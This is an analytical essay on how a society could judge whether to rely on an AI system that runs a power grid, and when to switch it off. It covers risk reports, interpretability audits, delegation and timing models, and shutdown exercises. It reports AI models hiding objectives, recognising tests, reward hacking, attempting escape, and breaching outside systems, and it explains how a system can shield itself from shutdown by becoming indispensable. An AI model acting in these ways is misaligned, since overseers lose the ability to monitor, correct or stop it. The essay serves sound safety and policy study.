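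METR's reviewers doubted that claim. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on their training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They took no new measurements, worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication, though it removed nothing.

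A year earlier, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had also relied partly on the limited capability of the models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. This kind of argument stops holding as models improve. In November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk through automating AI research, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The grid authority could not use the argument in any case, because it needs a system capable enough to run the grid, and any such system can also black out the country.

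### What the records of misbehaviour measure

Frequent, minor misconduct is much easier to measure. Suppose a tester gives two AI agents the same 1,000 tasks, on all of which they could cheat. One agent cheats on eight tasks and the other on 500.

A difference that large would help anyone choosing between the two. But even the better rate is 8,000 times one in a million, and it measures cheating on the tester's own tasks, not the chance of grave harm. A low rate alone also can't show whether a model dislikes cheating or recognises the test.

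In the four hacking incidents Anthropic described, models gained unauthorised access to other people's systems. Anthropic's account covers only discovered cases and gives no failure rate, but it shows that such access has happened outside invented scenarios. According to Ryan, Anthropic has since paused many of the evaluations that give models internet access, and it monitors in real time the web-search tests that still need a connection.

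One of the four incidents happened in January 2026, but Anthropic came across the transcripts only in August, while gathering material for METR. Slow or incomplete detection makes every clean record weaker evidence of safety, since the 3/n rule assumes that people notice each failure. If monitors catch only half of the failures, the upper bound doubles to 6/n, and if they catch one in a hundred, it rises to 300/n. If the system concealed its failures, a clean record could provide almost no evidence of safety.

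### How much better evidence can help

Some researchers expect most AI failures to be accidents, which would make testing more informative. In a paper presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, Anthropic researchers compared models' answers over repeated attempts at the same task. The errors became less consistent as tasks became harder, a pattern the researchers called a "hot mess". They predicted that future systems would sometimes cause industrial accidents but would be less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Inconsistent errors should appear about as often in realistic tests as in use, so the 3/n rule would apply to them.

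Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, accepts the measurements but disputes the conclusion that organisations should therefore concentrate on accidents. The method needs tasks with known right answers, which open-ended work usually lacks. The objection seems sound, because scattered mistakes on hard problems are a reason to expect many accidents but do not show that a model has no consistent aims in easier situations.

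Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, addresses a model's aims more directly. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the team that could only send it questions failed. Inspecting a model's internals can therefore find things that questioning misses. But three successes in three attempts are compatible with a method that misses such an objective up to 63% of the time. The teams also knew there was something to find, and the researchers had planted it.

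Interpretability can also help when a model recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) describes experiments that suppressed internal signals associated with recognising a test. Misbehaviour increased in some of these experiments, which gave Anthropic a rough idea of how much the model's good conduct depended on recognising tests.

Developers are also learning where some bad behaviour comes from. Anthropic found reward hacking (earning the reward without doing the task properly), broken tasks or misconfiguration in more than 10% of the environments it used to train its models. As an experiment, it trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed reward hacking. In simulations, that model tried to escape its test environment, attack outside systems and rewrite its own reward. The same model had done nothing comparable before this training.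 Developers can repair such environments, but Anthropic acknowledged that the result does not rule out other causes.

How much this should reassure the grid authority depends on the claim. The authority can learn a lot about ordinary forecasting errors. Fifteen years contain about 131,000 hours, so if the hours were roughly independent and none brought a serious error, the upper bound on the chance of one would be about one in 44,000 per hour. The authority can also learn something about the system's aims. If, in the earlier example, inspection and better-disguised tests cut the chance of a harmful system passing everything from a half to a tenth, the chance that a system with a clean record is harmful would fall from about one in a hundred to about one in 500. These inputs are invented, but a fivefold improvement would be worthwhile, even though one in 500 is still far from one in a million.

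The available evidence gives the least support to the claim that the system would stay loyal when it could defect and succeed. A long record of good behavior adds little, and interpretability research has so far been more convincing at finding planted objectives than at showing that a model has none. For some tasks the authority may not need that claim, because it can check each command before carrying it out rather than having to trust the system that issued it.

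## When is it reasonable to start relying on it?

In year one, the dispatchers still run the grid, and the authority must decide how much of their work to hand over to the system. Relying on it could be reasonable even though the authority cannot be sure of its aims, because people often sensibly give decisions to others whose interests differ from their own. An investor may use a financial adviser whose fees she resents, because the adviser knows the markets better than she does.

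Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, work out when it is rational to delegate to such a system. They weigh an agent's values (how closely its objectives match those of the person delegating), its accuracy (how well its beliefs fit the facts) and its reach (which problems and options are open to it).

### What can make up for the wrong values?

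In one example, a box holds −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely. Alice can open it and take what is inside, or leave it shut and get nothing. If she decides for herself, she opens it and gains 2 on average. Bob, who could decide for her, knows more because he first sees one of the values that the box does not hold. If he wanted exactly what Alice wants, he would leave the box shut after seeing the 8 and open it otherwise, and her average gain would rise to 2.33.

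But opening a box is worth 4 more to Bob than to her half the time, and 3 less the other half. He therefore opens some boxes she would want shut and leaves shut some she would want open, so her average falls to 1.92. His knowledge raises her average by 0.33 and his different values lower it by 0.42, so she should narrowly prefer to choose for herself. Herrmann and colleagues use a different scoring rule and reach the same conclusion.

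Access to better options can make an agent worth relying on. In another of their examples, Alice faces one of three boxes at random and earns 0.67 on average by opening only those worth opening. Bob now has the same values and beliefs as Alice but also has access to two better boxes, and his average over all five is 1.90. Alice would gain from using him even if he kept 1.20 each time for himself. An agent with access to much worse boxes could just as easily ruin her.

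Handing over *every* decision is far more demanding. Suppose first that the agent shares Alice's values. A theorem from 2021, which the paper builds on, shows that she should delegate any possible decision only if she totally trusts the agent's judgement:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[X \mid \mathbb{E}(X) \ge t] \ge t$$

Here 𝔼(X) is the value the agent expects X to have, and 𝔼 with the subscript π is what Alice expects. Whenever she learns that the agent expects at least t, she must also expect at least t. Herrmann and colleagues then allow the agent's values to differ from Alice's. They prove that, once Alice knows the agent's beliefs and values, the agent must prefer one option to another whenever she does. If the two rank even one pair of options differently, one of the possible decisions is a choice between just those two, and the agent will get it wrong.

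A narrower range of decisions can hide such disagreements. Suppose Alice will be offered a ticket that pays €1 if it rains, at a price she does not yet know. She thinks rain is 50% likely. A forecaster always says either 60% or 40%, and she believes he is far too timid, because she thinks it always rains when he says 60% and never rains when he says 40%. She should let him decide whether to buy, because he does at least as well as she would alone, whatever the price. They still disagree about some tickets. If the price is 90 cents and he says 60%, she would want to buy and he would refuse, but she would not have bought that ticket without him either.

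The authority could therefore reasonably delegate routine balancing alone, but the calculation depends on probabilities for the system's values, and tests give only poor estimates of these. The authority compares each handover with what the dispatchers could do instead. After five years of automatic balancing they can do less, so the next handover looks better than it would have in year one. A series of decisions that are each rational could end close to universal delegation, which needs near-perfect alignment. To avoid this, the authority would have to count the loss of its fallback against the first handover.

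### When doing without is also deadly

Alice can leave the box shut and lose nothing, but Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers people who will die if they don't take the risk. He compares launching superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, to heart surgery. The patient might die on the operating table, but without the operation his disease will kill him within months or years. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could cure most of what kills them.

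He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence ended ageing, everyone might keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which corresponds to a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching then raises life expectancy if

$$(1-x)\cdot 1400 > 40 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x < 1-\frac{40}{1400} \approx 97\%$$

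The 97% limit comes only from the ratio of the two lifespans. A lifespan 35 times as long justifies a gamble that fails up to 34 times in 35. If success gave people only 60 years instead of 1,400, the limit would be 33%.

This version also assumes that people must launch now or never. In Bostrom's next model they can wait, and the risk falls by a fixed proportion each year as safety research advances. Meanwhile, people go on dying at the usual rate. Write m₀ for the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ for the rate after a successful one (1/1400), and r for the rate at which the risk declines. People live longest on average if they launch once the risk has fallen to

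$$p^* = \frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+r}$$

If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, r is about 0.105 and p* is about 19%. A risk that starts at 50% takes a little over nine years to fall to that level. If research cuts the risk by only 1% a year, waiting helps so little that p* rises to 69%, and people facing a 50% risk should launch at once.

Bostrom's formulas give these limits under other assumptions. "Discounted" means that each year of life counts for 3% less than the year before it.

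| Assumptions | Launch if the risk is below |
|---|---|
| Now or never, 1,400 years if it succeeds | 97% |
| Now or never, 1,400 years, discounted | 44% |
| Waiting possible, risk falls 10% a year | 19% |
| Waiting possible, discounted | 15% |
| Waiting possible, discounted, life afterwards twice as good | 25% |
| Waiting possible, discounted, life afterwards infinitely good | 34% |

Most surprisingly, the last row shows that even an infinitely good future does not justify launching when the risk is above about a third, because waiting for a safer launch would bring the same future a little later.

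Safety research may not advance steadily, though. Bostrom expects it to speed up once researchers have the finished system to study, and to slow again after they have solved the easier problems. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and pause for a few months or years before deploying it fully, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A pause at that point has another advantage for a society worried about dependence. Nobody relies on the system yet, so D is close to zero. If hospitals had already come to need the system, the same pause would mean shutting down something they depended on.

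A pause can also go wrong. If it comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse a later one. Work may move to less careful countries or to the military, or a temporary halt may become a permanent ban. Bostrom most favours a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead to take precautions, because that pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up.

He also models tests during the pause, assuming that a system with a 30% chance of causing catastrophe fails a test 30% of the time. People launch sooner after passes and later after failures. Testing helps on these assumptions, but the assumptions rule out a dangerous system that recognises the tests and passes every one. People who followed this policy would launch such a system early.

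### Objections to the surgery analogy

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom counts only people now alive, and considers mainly how long and how well they live. Many people also care about what happens to humanity after them. Häggström suspects that most people would be baffled if asked what chance of being killed by AI they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000. He thinks launching superintelligence morally requires the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, whatever the calculated effect on life expectancy. He also accuses Bostrom of setting up a motte-and-bailey, which means making a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged.

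Bostrom says openly that his analysis covers only existing people, leaves future generations to later work, and implies no particular policy. That seems a fair answer to the charge of evasion, but it doesn't make 97% a sensible limit for anyone who cares about the future.

A small extension of his inequality shows how much the limit depends on this. Suppose that, if humanity survives, each person now alive will be followed by 100 others who live 70 years each, with or without superintelligence. Extinction then destroys another 7,000 years of life for every living person, and the limit falls from 97% to 16%. With 1,000 successors each, it falls to 2%. One reply is that other dangers are growing, so humanity may not survive without AI either, and AI could reduce those dangers. That would raise the limit again, but only if AI removed more danger than it added.

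The analogy also treats humanity as one patient, although, as Bostrom acknowledges, people would gain and lose very differently. By his timing formula, with risk falling 10% a year, someone who expects to live five more years should favour launching when the risk is 65%, while a child who expects to live 70 more should wait until it falls to 11%. He argues that giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier date, since the old, sick and poor have less to lose. But there is only one launch, so choosing the older person's date would expose the child to a 65% risk.

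Adding up years of life can also hide who receives them. Bostrom notes that x could stand for the expected share of the population that dies. A launch certain to kill 96% of humanity and give everyone else 1,400 years would then pass his first test, because 4% of 1,400 is 56, which is more than 40, even though few people would call it a success.

Finally, the benefits may not arrive, because even a harmless superintelligence might fail to stop ageing, or its owners might keep the treatment for themselves. If a harmless launch had only a one in ten chance of bringing the long lifespan, the now-or-never limit would be 77%, and at one in a hundred it would be 25%. Medicine might also produce effective anti-ageing treatments without superintelligence, and Bostrom agrees that this would justify a much longer wait.

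### How much danger is prosperity worth?

Many systems would mainly make people richer, as the grid system did when it saved fuel. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how long a society should run an AI that raises consumption by a rate g each year but has a yearly chance δ of ending humanity. His answer is to continue until

$$v(c) = \frac{g}{\delta}$$

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 in the United States today, since policymakers value a year of life at around $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000. As people grow richer, v rises, because they have more to live for and less use for extra money.

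Suppose that AI brings 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, so that g/δ is 10. Society should run the AI until v has risen from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, which economists call log utility, v rises slowly. Society runs the AI for 40 years, becomes 55 times richer and accepts a one in three chance of extinction. Under a more cautious standard assumption, a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, society stops after four and a half years, when it is 57% richer and has accepted a 4% chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2%, g/δ is only 5, which is below v's starting value of 6, and society should not run the AI at all.

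With a coefficient of 2, well-being on Jones's figures is 6 today and could never exceed 7, even with infinite wealth, so a single gamble for unlimited riches would justify at most a one in seven chance of extinction. But Jones finds that people can reasonably accept much larger risks if AI also lowers death rates, because its benefits then come in the same units as the danger. He and Bostrom therefore disagree less than it appears from their numbers, since both accept high risks in exchange for much longer lives. Jones accepts only low risks when all that people gain is money.

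Growiec and Prettner reach a far stricter conclusion in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2026, first circulated in 2025). They consider a one-off chance of extinction in exchange for growth of 30% a year instead of 1.75%. With log utility, they find that a planner would tolerate a 45% risk. With a coefficient of 1.5, which they regard as realistic, the planner would tolerate only 0.28%, according to their table (their text gives 0.0028%).

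Much of that strictness comes from how far they assume people's consumption exceeds the minimum needed to survive. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. This figure appears to be a yearly income in dollars, with the minimum set at one dollar. At that level, well-being is so close to its ceiling that more growth can hardly improve it. If people consumed 50 times the minimum, the same formulas would allow a risk of about 9%. The sharp difference between the two kinds of utility would remain, but 0.28% should not be taken as a safety standard.

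People can also pay to reduce the risk instead of accepting or refusing it as it stands. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) notes that US policymakers value a life at around $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per capita.

In Jones's earlier model, people switch the AI off after 40 years of growth and keep their new standard of living forever. The assumption that they lose nothing by stopping is the model's most doubtful one for a society that might become dependent. The grid country could not switch its AI off and keep its standard of living. If it could never safely stop, it would have to weigh the benefits against a risk that continued indefinitely. At a risk of 1% a year, its chance of surviving a century would be about 37%.

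### Adopting it a little at a time

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) build their model around the difficulty of going back to an old technology. Each sector of the economy can keep the old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to be disastrous. If it does, some of the sectors that adopted it will be unable to switch back, and the damage will be proportional to how capable the technology has become.

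In one model, society learns by waiting. Suppose it starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a disaster is coming and that, if so, the disaster has a 10% chance of striking in any year. After ten years without a disaster, its estimate that one is coming falls to 27%, and after twenty, to 12%. The best plan is to start using AI in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage, then add more sectors at an increasing pace as confidence grows. For example, AI would order office supplies long before it ran the power grid.

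Acemoglu and Lensman also find that faster progress can be a reason to adopt more slowly. A more capable technology does more damage if it goes wrong, and a short delay loses little when most of the benefits lie in the future. Private firms tend to adopt too early, because they receive the profits but bear only part of the damage. A regulator could tax adoption in the dangerous sectors, or forbid it there until the risk has fallen far enough.

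The model assumes that society learns equally fast whether one sector or every sector uses the technology. The economist Joshua Gans disputes this kind of assumption. According to Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, which summarises his work, some harms are hard to assess without real deployment, so slowing adoption also slows learning. Gans limits the argument to deployments that people can reverse or repair. The grid authority could satisfy both sides by trying the system in one province while keeping dispatchers there in practice. It would learn from real use and could still go back.

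A more serious problem is the model's assumption that a disaster, if one is coming, is equally likely to strike at any time. Years without a disaster are reassuring in the model only because of that assumption, which is false for a system that behaves well only while people can still do without it. The authority would respond to such a system's disaster-free years by handing more over to it.

### Why rivals may start too soon

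In all these calculations, a single decision-maker chooses for everyone. Suppose instead that two rival countries are each deciding when to start relying on a military AI system. Starting now carries a 10% chance that the system causes a disaster for both countries. Spending two more years checking it first cuts that chance to 2%. If there is no disaster, the outcome is worth 100 to each country if they start at the same time, or 115 to the first and 75 to the second if one starts earlier.

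If both countries check, each can expect about 96. If one starts now while the other checks, the one that starts can expect 101 and the one that checks 66. If both start now, each can expect 81. Each country does better by starting now, whatever its rival does, so both start now and can expect 81 instead of 96, even though neither has misjudged the danger. A country that waits still faces most of the risk, because its rival's system can cause the disaster too.

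Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find a similar trap among firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. Above a certain market size, the firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that dividing the same total resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed and makes catastrophe more likely.

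Rivalry also weakens a common reason to wait. An investor who is unsure about a project can usually gain by waiting for more information, but waiting is worth less if someone else may take the prize first. Tan's *The Suicide Region* applies this model to states to explain why the United States and China are accelerating AI investment while acknowledging that it could end in catastrophe.

*Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and a co-author, argues that states misjudge their own interests when they race, because the case for racing underestimates the risks, overestimates the private benefits and neglects the alternatives. The size of the benefit matters in the example of the two countries. If moving first were worth 105 instead of 115, a country that started alone could expect only 93, and it would do better to keep checking as long as it believed that its rival was checking too. Each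 country would still rush if it expected the other to. An agreement to inspect each other's systems could then be enough to stop them rushing, but with a prize of 115 they would also need penalties for breaking the agreement.

The people who decide may also be unusually willing to gamble. Growiec and Prettner point out that a few political leaders and company heads will probably make the choice, and that their careers suggest little fear of this kind of risk. They calculate that moving from a risk-aversion coefficient of 1.5 to log utility raises the tolerable risk from 0.28% to 45%. A small group with different attitudes to risk could therefore accept a danger that most people would refuse, and be reasonable by its own standards.

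A country that is ahead can use its lead to make the system safer. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) calculates how much a one-year lead could reduce the risk for a company developing AI that outperforms top human experts. The company spends the year using all its computing power for safety research, then follows its original development plan. Because its computing power doubles every six months, the delayed plan takes an eighth of its computers instead of half, and the company can use many of the others for more safety research. In Gan's main scenario, going at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Delaying the plan for safety research cuts that to 8%, but customers lose 13% of the value of five years of service.

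The starting figures are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. If the research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no plan could keep the monthly risk under his ceiling and still finish before the rival caught up. The company would have to choose between exceeding the ceiling and letting the rival catch up, and commit to a plan before knowing how productive the research was.

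## When should a system that people need be switched off?

A society that relies on an AI system has to keep deciding whether to continue. Switching the system off is certain to cause harm, while the harm it would prevent may never happen. A short calculation shows how likely that possible harm must be to justify switching the system off.

### The stopping rule

Let P be the current probability that the system will defect if it keeps running, and L the harm that defection would do. D is the harm that stopping the system would do, as before, and s is the probability that a stop works. A stop could fail if, for example, the system has already copied itself elsewhere.

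If the country leaves the system running, its expected harm is P × L. If it stops the system, it suffers D for certain, and it still suffers L if the system was going to defect and the stop fails. Stopping is therefore better when

$$D + P(1-s)L < PL \quad\Rightarrow\quad P > \frac{D}{sL}$$

This rule only illustrates how the four quantities trade off against each other. Nobody could look up their values for a real power grid, and the rule treats all harm as if it could be added up on one scale.

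Suppose that defection would do 100 units of harm and that a stop always works. The grid authority thinks there is a 2% chance that its system is bad, meaning that the system will defect if left running. It has a monitor that catches 80% of bad systems and wrongly flags 4% of good ones. Out of 10,000 such systems, 200 would be bad, and the monitor would flag 160 of those along with 392 of the 9,800 good ones. If the monitor flags a system, the chance that it is bad is therefore 160 in 552, or about 29%.

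If stopping the system causes a loss of 5 units, the authority should stop it whenever P exceeds 5%. It should leave the system running before the alarm and switch it off afterwards, because the expected loss from leaving it running is then 29 units. If stopping causes a loss of 60 units, the threshold is 60%, and the authority should leave the system running after the same alarm, though it can still send in inspectors.

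### What dependence does to the evidence

In this example, a bad system is 20 times as likely as a good one to set off the alarm, so the alarm is quite strong evidence that the system is bad. The table shows how far that evidence supports switching the system off, depending on how much harm the shutdown would do.

| | D = 5 | D = 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop if the chance of defection is above | 5% | 60% |
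| How much likelier the evidence must be from a bad system than from a good one | 2.6 times | 74 times |
| Lowest starting suspicion at which the alarm justifies a stop | 0.3% | 7% |

In the case where stopping the system is more harmful, an alarm would justify a stop only if the monitor wrongly flagged about 1% of good systems instead of 4%. Until then, the monitor is useless for this decision, because the authority would keep the system running whether or not the alarm went off. In the case where stopping is less harmful, the same monitor cuts the expected harm by about two thirds. A country can therefore lose most of the benefit of its monitor just by becoming more dependent on the system.

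The last row matters because people disagree about the starting suspicion, and tests can't settle the disagreement. At D = 5 this doesn't change the decision, because an optimist who starts at 0.5% and a pessimist who starts at 10% should both stop after the alarm. At D = 60 only the pessimist should stop, so with greater dependence, what the country does is determined by whose starting suspicion it uses.

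A second alarm, if independent of the first, would raise P to 89%, enough to justify a stop even at D = 60. But a harmless quirk that set off the monitor once, such as unusual routing in a heatwave, would probably set it off again. A monitor can also miss the same attack repeatedly. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, published in September 2026, Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks designed for the test. The monitoring caught eight attacks every time but never caught 20 of the others. More runs of the same monitor would probably have helped very little with those 20.

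The example keeps L at 100 while D rises, but a system that people need more can also hurt them more by withdrawing its help. Suppose that defection does 95 units of harm and also deprives the country of the service, so that L is 95 + D. At D = 5, L is still 100 and the threshold doesn't change. At D = 60, L becomes 155 and the threshold falls from 60% to 39%. The authority should still leave the system on after an alarm that raises P to 29%.

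A system can therefore protect itself from being switched off by making itself needed. In the original example, with L fixed at 100, the alarm no longer justifies a shutdown once D passes 29. The system can reach that point without becoming safer or deceiving anyone, just by being useful enough that people give up their alternatives. Its operator gains from this protection too, and may have a more obvious motive for making the system needed. But a rising D is not a sign of bad aims, because D would also rise if a perfectly loyal system did its job well.

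### The price of waiting

With a 29% chance of disaster, most people would want to find out more before doing anything. Suppose inspectors could settle the question in a month, and a bad system has a 10% chance of defecting during that month. If stopping the system does 5 units of harm, waiting is slightly better than stopping it at once. The expected harm from waiting is 4.2 units, of which 2.9 come from a possible early defection and 1.3 from having to stop the system if the inspectors find it bad. If a bad system's chance of defecting within the month is above about 13%, the authority should stop it immediately.

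At D = 60 the authority should wait even if that chance is 20%. The expected loss from waiting would then be 20 units, compared with 29 for keeping the system running without an inspection and 60 for stopping it now. So the more dependent country has a good reason to tolerate a month of danger that the less dependent country should refuse. The example is tilted in favor of waiting, since it assumes that inspectors can reach a definite answer.

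Delay can also make a later stop less likely to work. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for the research organisation RAND (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), warns that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the danger. D may also keep rising as more dispatchers retire. An authority loses little by waiting a month for evidence, but after five years that evidence may no longer be enough to justify a stop.

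OpenAI uses a deadline to decide when to pause suspicious AI activity. It overhauled its procedures in 2026 after AI agents escaped its controls and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), its monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams when it finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary. If they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

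This rule reverses the usual burden of proof, because doubt leads to a stop. That makes sense where D is low. The rule covers training and evaluation and, for OpenAI's Astra models, other internal work with tools, so a needless pause mostly delays research. If a pause caused a loss of 0.1 units on the scale of the example, a 0.1% chance of defection would be enough to justify it. A grid authority with D = 60 could not sensibly copy the rule. An engineer given half an hour to explain some odd routing would often fail, and the authority would then black out the country over a fault that was probably harmless.

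The deadline also begins only once someone has received an alert. OpenAI aims to issue alerts within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting worrying activity, so up to an hour could pass before a pause. According to Axios, OpenAI says that its present monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. If the company's own reconstruction is right, faster detection would have gained far more time than a shorter deadline. OpenAI eventually wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown automatically.

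### Why people may not stop when they should

A person still has to order the shutdown. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, the December 2025 analysis of human controllers, lists four ways a safety action can go wrong: people can fail to take it, take it when it isn't needed, take it at the wrong time, or keep it up for the wrong length of time. The reluctant controllers it describes make the first mistake, because they see that they should switch a system off but will not do it.

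The stopping rule helps to separate good reasons for reluctance from bad ones. D should include the disruption of an essential service, because the public would suffer it, but not the damage to a minister's reputation. Suppose the true value of D is 5, but the minister privately adds 30 for the damage to her career. She will then act as if the threshold were 35%, and will keep the system running after an alarm that should have led to a shutdown. She may sincerely believe that stopping would do the country too much harm.

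The controller also has reason to expect blame. In the example, 392 of every 552 alarms are false, so even if she follows the rule perfectly at D = 5, about seven in ten of her stops will be needless. Each needless stop is obvious. A stop that prevents a disaster also removes the best evidence that it was necessary, so critics may count it as needless too. People who judge controllers by how often they were right will therefore teach them to stop the system too rarely.

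A long quiet period can weaken the controls further. The same analysis describes organisations that relax a safeguard because nothing has gone wrong, when they may only have been lucky. It also notes that a human controller may be too slow to react to a system that acts much faster, and would then have to predict trouble instead. But it covers only the people who directly control a system, not the layers of management and regulation above them. A decision to shut down a national grid would probably have to pass through several of those layers, and each could add reasons for delay.

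At D = 60 the minister would be right to leave the system on, but from outside she might look just like a minister protecting her career. It is easier to tell the two apart if the authority wrote down its estimate of D, and the evidence that would justify a stop, before the alarm went off. Few organisations seem to have done this. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control over an AI system should trigger an emergency response, and no consistent approach in companies' safety frameworks. They recommend that developers define how a warning reaches the people who can act on it, and that they practise the process regularly.

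A single national threshold would be a mistake, though. It could be right to stop an AI that schedules hospital appointments but not an equally suspect AI that balances the grid. The grid's threshold would also need revising as D changed, because a threshold set when the authority still had dispatchers would be out of date once they were gone.

### What a full stop would involve

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise on how a government might try to stop AI systems in an emergency. In each of four runs, players acted as the US National Security Council. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former officials and the rest were analysts. They first learned of a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, water and power systems, which had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the story, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried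 it out and were spreading around the world.

In all four runs, the players doubted that the United States could carry out a wide shutdown of the machines and infrastructure at risk. They wanted to shut down particular systems instead, but did not know which ones. They asked for a list of vulnerable infrastructure to unplug first, and without one they used the government's general list of critical sectors. They also asked what their emergency measures would do to the economy and society, and wanted backups for services such as finance, food and health care.

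In other words, the players knew neither s nor D. They also could not be sure who was behind the attack. If it was China, they wanted to deter it, but if it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help. Some measures, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised, made sense either way. These were two-hour exercises with an invented crisis, so they are better evidence of what experienced people would look for than of what a government could do. But several players had held senior posts, and it is worrying that they had to ask for something as basic as a list of what to unplug.

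The most extreme measures look even worse. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three things the United States could do quickly and alone against a hostile AI that had spread across the world: set off nuclear explosions in space to disable electronics, shut down the global internet, or release other AI systems to fight it.

Nuclear explosions might do more damage to people than to the AI. Buildings would shield much of the equipment inside them, nobody could know the effect without trying it, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate. Shutting down the internet would disrupt finance, public safety and the control of factories and utilities. The shutdown would probably be incomplete, because the internet has few central points of failure, and it would contain the AI without removing it.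 People would have to organise the rest of the response without the internet. Vermeer thinks AI tools would do less collateral damage and might be more effective, but they are speculative and could themselves escape control.

He concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable. For such measures, the harm from stopping (D) is enormous and the chance of success (s) is low, so the stopping rule can give a threshold above 100%. For example, if a stop does 60 units of harm and works half the time, it is not worth attempting against a defection that would do 100 units of harm, even when the defection is certain.

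Vermeer left out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre, which would often be better when authorities know where the AI is. The imaginary grid system runs in a few known buildings, so the authority could probably switch it off. The difficulty is D. This is almost the reverse of the emergencies in the RAND studies, where the AI is so widespread that the government may not be able to stop it at all.

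In June 2026, the US government forced a sudden shutdown of two AI models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that an export control order received on 12 June barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that Anthropic had to disable both models for all its customers to comply. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported frustration across the cybersecurity and technology industries. Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5 about two weeks after the order, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

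This episode suggests that stopping a model can be easy when one company controls access to it and the model does not resist. The harm was probably modest, since Anthropic's other models stayed available and few customers are likely to have depended on these two for survival. A company using one of them to find flaws in a hospital's software would have been worse off, because attackers would have kept working during those two weeks.

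### Stopping part of the system

A partial stop may be worthwhile even when a full stop would do a country too much damage. Suppose that at D = 60 the grid authority could switch the system off in some provinces and let the remaining dispatchers run them on reduced power. This causes a loss of 10 units and prevents 40% of the harm from defection. After the alarm, the expected loss is 29 if the system keeps running everywhere, 60 with a full stop, and about 27 with a partial stop (10 plus 60% of 29), so the partial stop is narrowly the best choice.

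With these figures, the authority should do nothing while P is below 25%, stop part of the system between 25% and 83%, and stop all of it above 83%. Without the partial option, it should stop the whole system above 60%. The partial option therefore lets the authority act on much weaker evidence, but also gives it a reason to wait for stronger evidence before a full stop.

The gain from a partial stop could easily be lost. Switching off a hostile system in some provinces would alert it to people's suspicions, and it might then do as much harm as it could in the others. If the partial stop prevented only 30% of the harm instead of 40%, its expected loss would rise to about 30, and the authority would do slightly better to leave everything running while it investigated.

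In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) makes a related distinction between accidents and systems that work against people. For accidents, such as AI systems interacting too fast for people to follow, he recommends circuit breakers, which cut a connection automatically and are easy to reset. Stock exchanges already use them to halt trading when share prices fall steeply. For a system that is working against people, he recommends deliberate steps of increasing severity, each of which stays in force until someone has verified that the danger is over.

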